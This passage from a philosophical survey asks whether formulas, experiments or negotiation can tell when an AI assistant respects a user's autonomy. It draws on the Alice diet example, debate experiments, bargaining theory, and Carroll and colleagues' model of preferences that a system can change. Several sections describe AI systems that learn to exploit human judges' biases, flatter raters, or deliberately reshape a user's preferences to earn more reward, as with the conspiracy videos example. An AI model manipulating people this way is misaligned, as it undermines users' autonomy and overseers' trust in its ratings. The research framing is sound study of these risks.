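The papers also differ on whether autonomy is a feeling or a material condition. Eighty considered only material matters, such as whether a disabled person could travel alone, and 46 considered only experience. Researchers often measure experience with questionnaires, including those from self-determination theory. Some use temporal binding instead. When people cause a sound by pressing a button, they tend to perceive the press and the sound as closer together in time than they were, and researchers treat the size of this error as a sign of how strongly people feel they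 caused the sound. The method avoids asking people how they feel, but two recent papers in the review found its relationship to conscious experience unclear. It also works over fractions of a second, so it would reveal little about the effect of a month of messages praising burgers.

Short-term autonomy can conflict with long-term autonomy. Bennett and colleagues describe people who block distracting websites, giving up some control now to pursue longer-term goals. Alice did something similar when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. A one-evening study might find that the refusal frustrated her, while a year-long study might find that she was glad of it. The review found no paper that measured outcomes such as well-being or sense of self before and after people used a technology, or that followed them over the long term. Such studies might in principle settle how an assistant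 affects Alice's life, but few of these researchers had tried to run one.

Bennett and colleagues want researchers to say which aspect of autonomy they are studying and how it relates to the others, instead of adopting a single definition. This would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which aspect an assistant must protect to respect Alice.

### Testing human judgement

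Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that AI researchers must study people to train AI systems that do what people want. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people which actions or outcomes are better and train a system on the answers. But people are biased, lack expert knowledge and have limited time to think, and some ways of asking produce better answers than others. How well the training works therefore depends partly on human psychology, which researchers can learn about only by experiment.

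Irving and Askell illustrate this with debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the truth is easier to defend than a lie, so systems trained to win will give true and useful answers. If the judge is good enough, debate exposes her mistakes and improves her judgement, but otherwise the systems may learn to exploit her biases. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates these cases, and say that nobody knows whether people are above it.

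AI systems in 2019 could not debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all the parts. In one prototype, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them lies about which animal it is. Both argue and draw rectangles to show where features are, and at the end each can reveal one pixel. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In an informal debate between experts on computer science, however, the non-expert judge chose the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't noticed. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

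Irving and Askell also announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists. Later experiments elsewhere confirmed that the way a debate is set up affects the results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) that people did no better after reading one argument for each of two answers. Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters respond to each other in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges who had not read the passage chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

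These experiments concern truth, but they also bear on autonomy. The history test in the previous section depends on whether Alice would reject a preference after reflecting on how she came to have it. Irving and Askell consider a similar standard, the answer a person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding biases. They doubt that this is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of brain processes. If Alice's conclusions after reflection depend on who explains the history to her, the test has no single result, and an experiment could reveal this.

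However, experimenters can test whether judges reach the right answer only if they know that answer themselves. They can know whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, but they have no answer key for whether refusing Alice's order respected her. Irving and Askell suggest a partial solution for job applications. Researchers may not know whom an employer should hire, but most would agree that the decision should not depend on whether an applicant's name sounds white or African American. Researchers could similarly check whether people's judgements about Alice change with her name or the assistant's accent. This could expose bad judgements, but judgements that pass the check could still be wrong.

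### The value of deciding for oneself

If the assistant would choose slightly better dinners than Alice, its designer needs to know how much better they must be before she would want it to decide. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to measure this kind of preference. People may keep control only because they expect better results, so the experiment has to separate the value of deciding from the value of the outcome.

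The experimenters paired participants, and one member of each pair could make a decision that affected both or delegate it to the other. The results depended partly on chance and partly on the effort of whoever made the decision. Those who held the right to decide stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person before delegating. At that minimum, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive. Each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs, and the participants later priced both gambles when nobody had a decision to make. If they cared only about results, the two prices should be the same.

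Suppose keeping control gives a participant a gamble she values at 100 points, and she requires one she values at 115 points before she will delegate. Deciding for herself is then worth 15 points to her. Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of participants placed a positive value on deciding, beyond any benefit from the results.

No axiom in the earlier sections supplies such a number. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms imply that two options offer more freedom than one, but not how much better dinner must be to make up for losing the choice. An experiment can therefore help calibrate a formula that weighs control against results. But knowing how much someone values control does not settle whether an assistant respects it. If Alice would let a stranger choose her dinner for 15 points, an assistant that chooses for her without asking and gives her 20 has still not respected her decision.

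The value people place on decision rights also depends on who is deciding. A later experiment found that when team members agreed easily, the team valued these rights much less than individuals did, and often hardly at all. Teams that had conflicts in reaching a decision valued them very highly. A designer could not simply apply a figure from individuals to a family that shares an assistant.

### From axioms to a survey

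Bavetta and Navarra's measure of autonomy freedom combines axioms and data. In their chapter *Measuring autonomy freedom*, which shares its title with Bavetta and Peragine's paper, they value choice for the process of choosing, rather than for its own sake or for its results. On this view, a measure of autonomy should assess how rich a person's deliberation is. In the theory, this means counting the options that rank first under her possible preferences, as Bavetta and Peragine do.

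To apply the formula directly, researchers would need lists of each person's options and possible preferences, which no international survey collects. Bavetta and Navarra instead used the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they feel they have over how their lives turn out. The political theorist Keith Dowding describes the book as measuring how free people feel, which is quite different from counting their options. The axioms explain why autonomy might be worth measuring, but they do not show that someone who answers 8 has more options that come first under her possible preferences than someone who answers 6.

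With the estimates, researchers can study questions that they could not study with the axioms alone. Bavetta and Navarra conclude that differences in autonomy freedom help explain why some people want more income redistribution than others, and why some wealthy countries spend more on welfare. These patterns would be surprising if the survey answers were meaningless. But they might also arise because people who feel in control of their lives think that others could be too. The answers would then reflect a belief about how life works, whether or not those people had richer deliberations or better options.

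### The formalists' replies

Defenders of formal criteria reply that people can feel autonomous without being autonomous. If the assistant has soothed away Alice's worries about her health, she may fully agree that her choices express who she is. The assistant would then get an excellent score for an influence that might fail Christman's test. Bennett and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this difference between feeling and being autonomous. They describe workers who could organise their own tasks but, as a result, suffered stress, did uncounted work and skipped toilet breaks.

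*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains how feelings can mislead people even when nobody intends to manipulate them. People normally rely on feelings of doubt or ease to tell whether a decision is going well. AI systems often give no warning when they are wrong, so a doctor using one may feel that the work is going smoothly while she makes decisions that do not serve her own aims. She would then report on a questionnaire that the work went smoothly, and her answers would not reveal the errors.

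This objection is strong against relying on questionnaires but weaker against experiments in general. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which an AI tool helped students review each other's work. When researchers removed the tool, the students did significantly worse, writing shorter and more generic comments. The researchers found this by comparing what the students wrote, without asking whether they felt competent. Trials of manipulation by AI can likewise measure what people choose, even if they don't notice being manipulated.

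Even when an experiment shows how people have changed, researchers need a concept of autonomy to decide which changes matter. Buijsman and colleagues, for example, think that a programmer who can no longer code well alone may have lost nothing important if she and her AI assistant achieve more together. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious.

Researchers need a concept of autonomy before they can write a questionnaire about it. To write their new autonomy question, Martela and Ryan consulted the theory's definition and asked seven experts in the theory for comments. They then checked the question against an existing scale from the same theory and against measures of well-being. If they had started from Christman's account, they might have asked people where their desires came from and whether they would accept those desires after learning more. Surveying more people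 would make the results of either questionnaire more precise, but would not show which one measures autonomy.

Anyone who designs or interprets a study with people must already have decided, partly by argument, what would count as respect for autonomy. This counts against the claim that only such studies can show whether a system respects autonomy. It does not favour mathematics over experiments, since formulas also presuppose a concept of respect. Even with that concept settled, researchers may still need to find out how people react to a particular assistant to judge whether it meets the standard.

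Results from one group of people may also not hold for another. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that differed in how they treated eleven ethical principles, including freedom and autonomy. They used these choices to estimate how much each principle mattered to participants. People generally prioritized privacy, fairness and transparency, but their preferences differed between countries and between medical, financial and educational uses. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility.

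A designer who used these answers to decide how much autonomy should count would need different numbers for different countries and products. That might be reasonable if the aim is to offer people what they want, but it would be odd if the aim is to respect them, because a person does not lose her claim to autonomy by living among people who are indifferent to it. Sampling more countries would improve the estimates but would not answer this objection.

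Studies can sometimes show that a result carries over, as the students' answers in four countries suggest for the link between need satisfaction and well-being. The conditions that future assistants will create are harder to sample. Irving and Askell ask whether people who judge arguments well in one subject also do so in others, because otherwise a test on today's questions would be weak evidence of how they will handle new arguments from more capable systems. Similarly, someone who has used an assistant for ten years may react to its advice differently from a volunteer who has used it for an hour.

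## The view that neither a formula nor an experiment can settle it

If formulas and questionnaires both presuppose a concept of respect, somebody has to choose that concept. People who hold this view regard the choice as a moral question that the people concerned have to answer among themselves. Researchers answer it for them when they choose a formula's assumptions or decide what an experiment will measure, and readers may then mistake that answer for a mathematical or experimental result.

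A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 is a good example. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that AI researchers have used it to argue for adding up people's preferences. Suppose a system chooses on behalf of n people. The system and the people all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, the people share the same beliefs, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever all of them do. Its score for an outcome x must then be

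U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where U₁ is how much the first person wants x, and so on. The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people she would turn out to be should treat each as equally likely. That is a moral argument, and a reader can accept every line of the proof and still reject it.

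Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, doubts that people always have a definite preference for experimenters to measure. He describes an experiment in which people heard an annoying sound and then considered hearing it again for a payment made up of the first three digits of their social security number. When the experimenters asked for the least they would accept, people with numbers above the median wanted 60% more than the others, although everyone knew where the first figure had come from. Sugden suggests there may be no truer preference behind these answers. If Alice's opinion of being refused is like this, researchers who ask for it will partly create it. But he calls the existence of stable preferences a contested hypothesis, not a refuted one, since some of these effects fade with experience.

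### Why opportunity might be impossible to measure

In *Measuring Opportunity* (1998), Sugden argued for measuring how much opportunity people have to satisfy preferences in general. Five years later, in *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003), he concluded that no measure could capture what makes opportunity valuable. His argument, which Garnett quotes and answers in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, runs roughly as follows:

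1. Opportunity matters partly because it gives people room to develop their individuality, including in ways that nobody has thought of yet.
2. To compare the opportunity in two sets of options, an analyst has to divide what people could do into separate options and decide how much these differ.
3. Any such division is arbitrary unless it rests on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want.
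4. Original people want things that these assumptions leave out.
5. Every measure is therefore biased against originality, which was one of the reasons for valuing opportunity in the first place.

Two examples illustrate the second and third steps. Most people would agree that someone who can become a poet or a baseball pitcher has more variety than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in the same game. Garnett points out that if we sorted careers by their first letter, "poet" and "pitcher" would belong together. We don't, because we share practical interests that make the first letter irrelevant. If Alice decided to cook only with what her neighbours were about to throw away, an analyst who had divided her evening into restaurants and recipes would have no entry for that choice.

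Ian Carter tries to avoid such assumptions by measuring freedom as the amount of physical change a person can bring about. Sugden asks why the analyst should take a physicist's perspective rather than a biologist's or an artist's. Carter replies that one can have moral reasons for choosing a measure that is neutral between moral views. Garnett thinks this reply misses Sugden's point that originality could come from anywhere, so a measure that made room for it would have to be neutral on every conceivable dispute. But Garnett agrees with Carter that freedom can be measured, because if we know why we value room for individuality, we have some idea of what to count and can argue about which measure counts it best.

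Garnett's reply answers the claim of impossibility, because a biased measure can still detect large changes. In his example, a dictator who has permitted only approved activities starts to permit a wide range of others. The range is wide by the dictator's own classification, but people almost certainly have more freedom than before. Economists still propose measures, including one in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (2025) that combines the diversity of people's options with their preferences. However, Garnett's own measure combines the number of options, their variety and the value of particular ones. He says, as people who hold the fifth view would, that only philosophical debate can settle how much variety should count relative to number.

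Sugden's own alternative, in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010), does not require a list of anyone's options. It also treats people as responsible for their choices, whether or not those choices are rational.

### Standing and agency

On relational accounts of autonomy, a person's social position is part of what makes her autonomous. The philosopher Marina Oshana argued in 1998 that people govern their own lives only if they have real power over them. Suppose Alice's health insurer owns her assistant and can raise her premium whenever it disapproves of what she eats. It has never done so, and she is content. Another customer has the same restaurants to choose from, the same wants and the same replies from her assistant, but no one else controls that assistant. The two women might get the same score on a count of options or a questionnaire. On Oshana's account, Alice is still less autonomous,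 because she eats what she likes only as long as the insurer lets her.

This is a good reason not to test an assistant in isolation, but a modeller could add the insurer and its powers to the formula. Relational accounts are harder to accommodate when they also make autonomy depend on whether others treat a person as entitled to answer for her own decisions. If experts decided what respects Alice without giving her a say, they would deny her some of the standing they meant to measure. Critics reply that relational accounts count too few people as autonomous. A nun who took a vow of obedience after years of thought has given up much of the power that Oshana requires, and it seems presumptuous to tell her that she doesn't govern her own life.

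Social conditions also shape what people value. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin holds that opportunities do too, and that nobody can construct a measure of well-being for comparing different bundles of opportunities. *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism* (2024) answers that economists can accept that opportunities shape people's values and still rely on their well-informed choices, because people have the right to decide what a good life is. On this view, refusing to measure well-being fails to respect people's preferences.

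Kantians object to how a system uses those preferences. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, because they can set goals for themselves. A system that maximises the satisfaction of Alice's preferences uses her choices as evidence of what will satisfy them. Once it can predict her choices, its objective provides no further reason to let her choose.

The formula that weighs what Alice wanted earlier against what she wants now has a related fault. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, object that adding up the preferences of a person's "time-slices" ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. Alice has one dinner to eat, so she has to decide which of her wishes to act on, and an assistant that acts on their sum makes that decision for her. This objection counts against maximising satisfaction but not against every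 formula, since Hooker and Kim's test, which is also in the Kantian tradition, doesn't add up preferences.

### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the story of Alice, propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They offer some suggestions about what that means, but think society has to decide.

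They say a good assistant does not presume to know what someone wants, so Alice's assistant shouldn't conclude from a month of salads that tonight's request is a lapse. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps by providing the relevant facts, without taking a view on which option is best. Alice's assistant could tell her how a burger affects her blood pressure, but not whether the burger is worth it. A good assistant also lets people's values change without manipulating them, so Alice's must not strengthen her craving, or soothe her worries about her health to keep her satisfied.

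These suggestions leave open whether to order the burger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate request, which favours refusing if the diet plan expresses Alice's values. The suggestion that hard choices should be left to her favours ordering it. Sugden would probably favour ordering it too. He describes buying a sweet drink on a hot day, though he normally dislikes sweet drinks and might have walked past if the shop had put them on a lower shelf. He still values being able to satisfy such desires, however arbitrary. He accepts that people sometimes have reason to restrict their own choices, but argues in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that they want to do so less often than one of his critics supposes.

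Dieters, doctors and developers could settle the matter by negotiating a rule. Suppose they agree that an assistant asked to enforce a plan must first ask how the user wants to be able to cancel it. If Alice chose a day's notice, the assistant refuses to place her order tonight but places it tomorrow if she still asks. If she chose to be able to cancel at once, it reminds her of the plan and then places the order. The rule might be wrong, but the people subject to it would know what it was and could try to change it.

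Studies with people would still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when developers train systems on people's ratings, the raters are mostly judging how well a reply meets a criterion, such as helpfulness, not saying what they want for themselves. A system can learn from these judgements how to apply a standard, but they don't justify the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, because most raters may overlook some forms of discrimination.

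### Bargaining between unequal parties

A company with millions of users can hire lawyers to negotiate its assistant's standard, while most users will never hear about the negotiation. The stronger party can also manipulate almost any sign that the weaker one consents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that fairness requires more than formal agreement. The standard should also benefit everyone compared with a fair starting position or, more demandingly, rest on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They say that this will take new institutions, and that letting a few developers decide how to weigh everyone's preferences would concentrate power even more. Where people cannot negotiate, they suggest using the standards people would agree to if they could. But working out what those standards are requires a model of the people and of the bargaining.

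Such models have existed since 1950, when the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the agreement that maximises

(u − d₁) × (v − d₂)

where u and v are what they get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get without one. Suppose users and a company can divide 100 points of benefit. If both would get nothing without an agreement, each gets 50. If the company would get 40 anyway, because the users have nowhere else to go, Nash's rule gives the company 70 and the users 30. The rule preserves the company's advantage. Anyone who thinks the result unfair has to argue that the company was not entitled to the 40, and Nash's axioms are silent on that.

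Formal theories can also give different answers from the same starting point. Suppose again that both parties would get nothing without an agreement. The company can gain at most 50 points, and it can have all 50 as long as the users take no more than 50. Beyond that, each extra point for the users reduces the company's gain by one, so the users can gain up to 100. Nash's rule gives each side 50. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could gain, which gives the users about 67 and the company about 33. Nash's axioms require the outcome to stay the same when agreements the parties would not have chosen are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace this with the requirement that a party must not lose when the range of possible agreements expands in its favour.

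People who hold the fifth view can use these theorems without giving it up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves expect to need bargaining theory. Negotiators can use the theorems to work out what they would lose under each principle, but they still have to choose one.

Sugden's argument about originality raises a different difficulty, because people who negotiate a standard will mostly think of typical users and may neglect someone like Alice with her neighbours' leftovers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems with different standards instead of one for everybody, which would help as long as unusual people can find an assistant that suits them.

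### Stating the standard, and the hope for a better formalism

Engineers cannot build or test an assistant from the instruction "be good at your job" alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and argue for formal theories of moral reasoning. They say that without such theories, the only general way to check whether a system reasons correctly is to compare it with human judgement, which is often wrong.

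One tool they mention is the argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It records which arguments defeat which others if they stand. A program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with what remains. For Alice, the arguments might be:

- A: refuse, because she asked the assistant to refuse.
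- B: order, because she has withdrawn that instruction. This attacks A.
- C: the withdrawal doesn't count, because the assistant wore her down. This attacks B.

Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. It then accepts A, and the assistant refuses. If the message log contains no mention of food by the assistant, a fourth argument defeats C, so the program accepts B and the assistant places the order. If A and B were the only arguments and each attacked the other, the program could defend either one and would have to leave the choice open. Anyone can check these steps, but people have to decide beforehand whether wearing someone down cancels her withdrawal, and what counts as wearing her down.

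Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), is more optimistic about mathematics. He suspects that before game theory, most people thought of cooperation and conflict as fuzzy human matters. Knowledge of them was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics until John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others gave it a mathematical form. Kulveit hopes for a similar breakthrough in describing agents made up of other agents, such as a company and its departments or a mind and its conflicting desires. He says the "holy grail" would be a formalism that can express concepts like kindness.

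Kulveit has in mind, for instance, how a person treats her own desires. Some people suppress many of them in a kind of internal dictatorship, while he tries to find arrangements in which his desires can trust the whole. Alice might suppress her craving for burgers, or she might compromise by eating one every Friday. The formalism he wants would distinguish the two, and might describe which ways of changing her values are fair. He does not have this formalism yet, and says he has no satisfactory answer even to what makes a group of agents a single larger agent.

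A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that in economics, politics and psychology, mathematics describes parts of a system, and people combine several tools to understand the whole. The commenter worried that AI safety researchers rely too much on formal methods. Kulveit replied that a mathematical specification of how values should evolve would hold up better as AI systems become more intelligent.

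His analogy is a good reason not to assume that a vague concept will stay vague. But game theory did not make moral choices unnecessary. The users and the company can calculate exactly what each bargaining rule would give them and still disagree about whether 50 points each is fairer than 67 and 33.

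## Can a formal model tell help from manipulation?

A formal criterion of respect for autonomy would have to distinguish fair ways of changing what Alice wants from manipulation, as would the formalism Kulveit hopes for. The five views differ on whether a mathematical model can do this. Carroll and colleagues, who wrote the story of Alice, studied the question by building a model in which a system can change what a person wants and working through small examples.

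### A model in which wants can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process and add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's cognitive state. It covers everything about her that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and her cognitive state becomes θ′ after the system takes action a. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ.

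Each reward function scores every action, including those the system takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. People have such preferences. For example, a sober man can want his friends to keep his car keys when he is drunk, whatever he says at the time.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing at each step. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or keep him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural preferences. His two reward functions are:

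| | Show videos | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants the system to show him the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants it to, even if he stops being one. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the designer has to decide which function to use.

### Why pleasing Bob at each moment means changing him

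An obvious choice is to score each action by what Bob wants at that moment. Suppose he starts with his natural preferences. If the system shows him videos at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, while he still objects, and gains 100 at each later step. Its total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H if it does nothing.

| Steps | Always show videos | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
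| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

If the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If her long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since people click according to what they want at that moment.

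Adjusting the scores would not permanently fix the objective. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the videos at −1,000, which would make doing nothing better over ten steps. But influenced Bob could then raise his own score to protect his videos, and natural Bob could respond by making his more negative. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the adjustments never end.

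In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system's choice is harder to defend. A person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15. Influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because her changed self scores both actions higher. A system that maximizes the total score therefore influences her against the wishes of both selves. Carroll and colleagues think it should respect her autonomy instead, and overriding her seems hard to justify unless satisfaction matters more than what she wants.

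### Why using Bob's first preferences can trap him

The designer could instead score every step by what Bob wanted at the start. This works well if he starts with his natural preferences, because the system then leaves him alone. But he may already have been a conspiracy theorist when the designer recorded what he wanted. The system will then keep showing him videos, and if he stops believing the theories, it will draw him back in, because the objections he has with his natural preferences don't count toward the score. Recording his preferences again later may not free him, because by then he will probably ask for more videos.

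Acting on someone's original preferences can also turn him against them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. His original preferences imply that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would lose 10 points of satisfaction at every step from then on.

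Carroll and colleagues count this as a failure, but it is less clear whether it fails to respect Derek's autonomy. He chose his ambition knowing that it might make him unhappy, and helping him pursue it could be respectful. The disrespect seems to start later, when he wants to stop and the assistant won't let him.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, "do nothing" and "show videos" are the best policies for Bob. He starts with his natural preferences unless otherwise noted, and his system looks at least three steps ahead unless it is short-sighted.

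| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Best policy for Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Show videos | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Show videos | Ignores everyone she was before |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing, or show videos if he starts out influenced | Can lock her in, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
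| Natural-shifts reward | That of the person she would have been at each moment without the system | Do nothing | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Do nothing | Rules out welcome changes too |
| Short-sighted reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing, or show videos if he is already influenced | Misses delayed harm |
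| Privileged reward | That of one self that the designer selects | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose the right self |
| Unanimity | Every self she could become | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective is the most permissive. Even with a single step, showing Bob the videos scores 100 by the preferences he ends up with, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a reply after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

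Planning only one step ahead protects natural Bob but fails with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that doesn't account for the later loss will always choose it. A horizon long enough to include that loss also makes it worthwhile to change Bob, so no single horizon is safe in both cases.

Only a well-chosen privileged self, unanimity and the constrained objective avoid what Carroll and colleagues consider bad influence in all three of these examples. The last two do so by being very cautious.

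### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become prefers it, or is indifferent, to the system's absence. In symbols, the policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of the self θ. Their unanimity objective, which they name ParetoUD, selects a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy beats by one self's standards without doing worse by another's. The test has the same form as Turner's non-obstruction, with possible selves in place of possible goals. It never compares one self's points with another's, so it avoids the objection that a unit of wanting tonight may not equal a unit of wanting last month.

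Carroll and colleagues give an example where the test permits action. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the assistant promoted. But the undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all rather have either career than remain undecided, so the test permits the assistant to persuade Taylor either way.

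Inaction is the only policy that passes the test for Bob. Each time the system shows him a video, natural Bob loses 110 points compared with inaction, so he vetoes every policy that includes a video. Influenced Bob would hate inaction, but he cannot veto it, because the test compares each policy with inaction, and inaction can't be worse than itself. Only inaction will pass wherever two possible selves disagree about everything the system might do.

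More capable systems make this worse. Suppose a tutor could teach Alice to read critically but could also turn her into someone who despises reading. The Alice who despises reading is one of the people she could become, so she gets a veto over the lessons, even though only a bad tutor would create her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in practice the test would probably recommend inaction much of the time. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, but suggest that if no useful policy passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

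A formal model also has to define what counts as inaction. A robot can stand still, but a video site has to put something on its front page. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Unanimity is too permissive as a criterion for autonomy, as well as too strict. It allows the assistant to choose Taylor's career without letting Taylor decide, even by falsely claiming that there is a shortage of teachers, as long as every possible Taylor scores the outcome above staying stuck.

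### The same numbers in another story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

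These numbers are the same as Bob's. The actions also have the same effects, since a nudge makes Diana energised just as a video makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and inaction reverses both. Apart from the names, the two models are identical, so any rule that uses only the model must treat Diana and Bob alike. Yet many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana and the video site should leave Bob alone. If they are right, every such rule gets at least one case wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the model's structure alone may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

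The argument depends on our judging the two cases differently, and we might not. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, and when they assess the objectives they call the nudge hard to judge and inaction more or less acceptable. The nudge may also seem better than the videos mainly because exercise is good for people. In that case the difference is in welfare, and the trainer might still fail to respect a tired adult who has said no.

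Changing only the trainer's message avoids this problem. Suppose one trainer reminds Diana, truthfully, that she usually feels better after a workout, and another tells her, falsely, that her sister is waiting at the gym. Both messages lead to the same workout and the same health benefit, and she might score them with the same four numbers, especially if she never discovers the lie. Yet the lie is plainly less respectful. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish the two messages, so the argument does apply to autonomy.

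However, this result does not rule out a formal criterion that works. If two cases differ in whether they respect someone, they must also differ in some fact, such as whether a message was true, and a modeller can add that fact. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on the model being incomplete, but they answer that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice, particularly if a designer has to get it all from people as scores. A modeller also cannot tell from the mathematics that something is missing. For example, a modeller looking at the table of Bob's scores would see no reason to ask whether the videos are true.

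Making θ part of the situation and using one reward function that depends on it does not work, because the designer still has to decide whether that function scores a video by Bob's preferences before he sees it, after he sees it, or at some other time. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, the problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function. The rewritten problem keeps that objective but does not help anyone choose it.

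### Modelling how the influence works

The most natural facts to add describe the method of influence. Kanwal and Tran keep separate variables for what a person wants, what she believes, what the system does, and how it presents information and options. One of their rules prohibits any influence by the system that is expected to increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. The false message about Diana's sister breaks this rule, but the truthful reminder does not. Bob's videos also break it if they convince him of something false.

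This is progress because it distinguishes cases that looked identical before. Applying the rule requires a standard of evidence, but for many claims that is easier to agree on than a standard of respect. However, the rule misses influence that involves no false belief. For example, an assistant that shows Alice pictures of burgers every evening strengthens her craving without telling her anything untrue.

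In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) discusses this kind of influence in the form of nudges, which change what people do without changing their options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. He argues that if AI systems nudge people throughout their lives, their priorities will become less and less their own, even if every nudge is good for them. He wants AI systems to imitate Socrates instead, asking open-ended questions that help people reach their own judgements. Diana's trainer, for example, might ask what she would like to have done by bedtime.

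A modeller could label some actions as open questions and others as nudges, and permit only the questions. But some questions are also nudges, such as "Do you really want to waste another evening?", and someone has to decide how to label them. One test would be whether people choose differently when the system rewords the same question. Koralus notes that such effects are less common than popular books suggest and that experience can weaken some of them. A modeller would therefore need evidence from people to tell whether a particular wording pushes Diana.

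### Removing the motive to manipulate

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid specifying which preferences or changes are good. They call part of a situation, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate influence could easily damage it. They train the system so that it gains nothing by influencing the delicate part.

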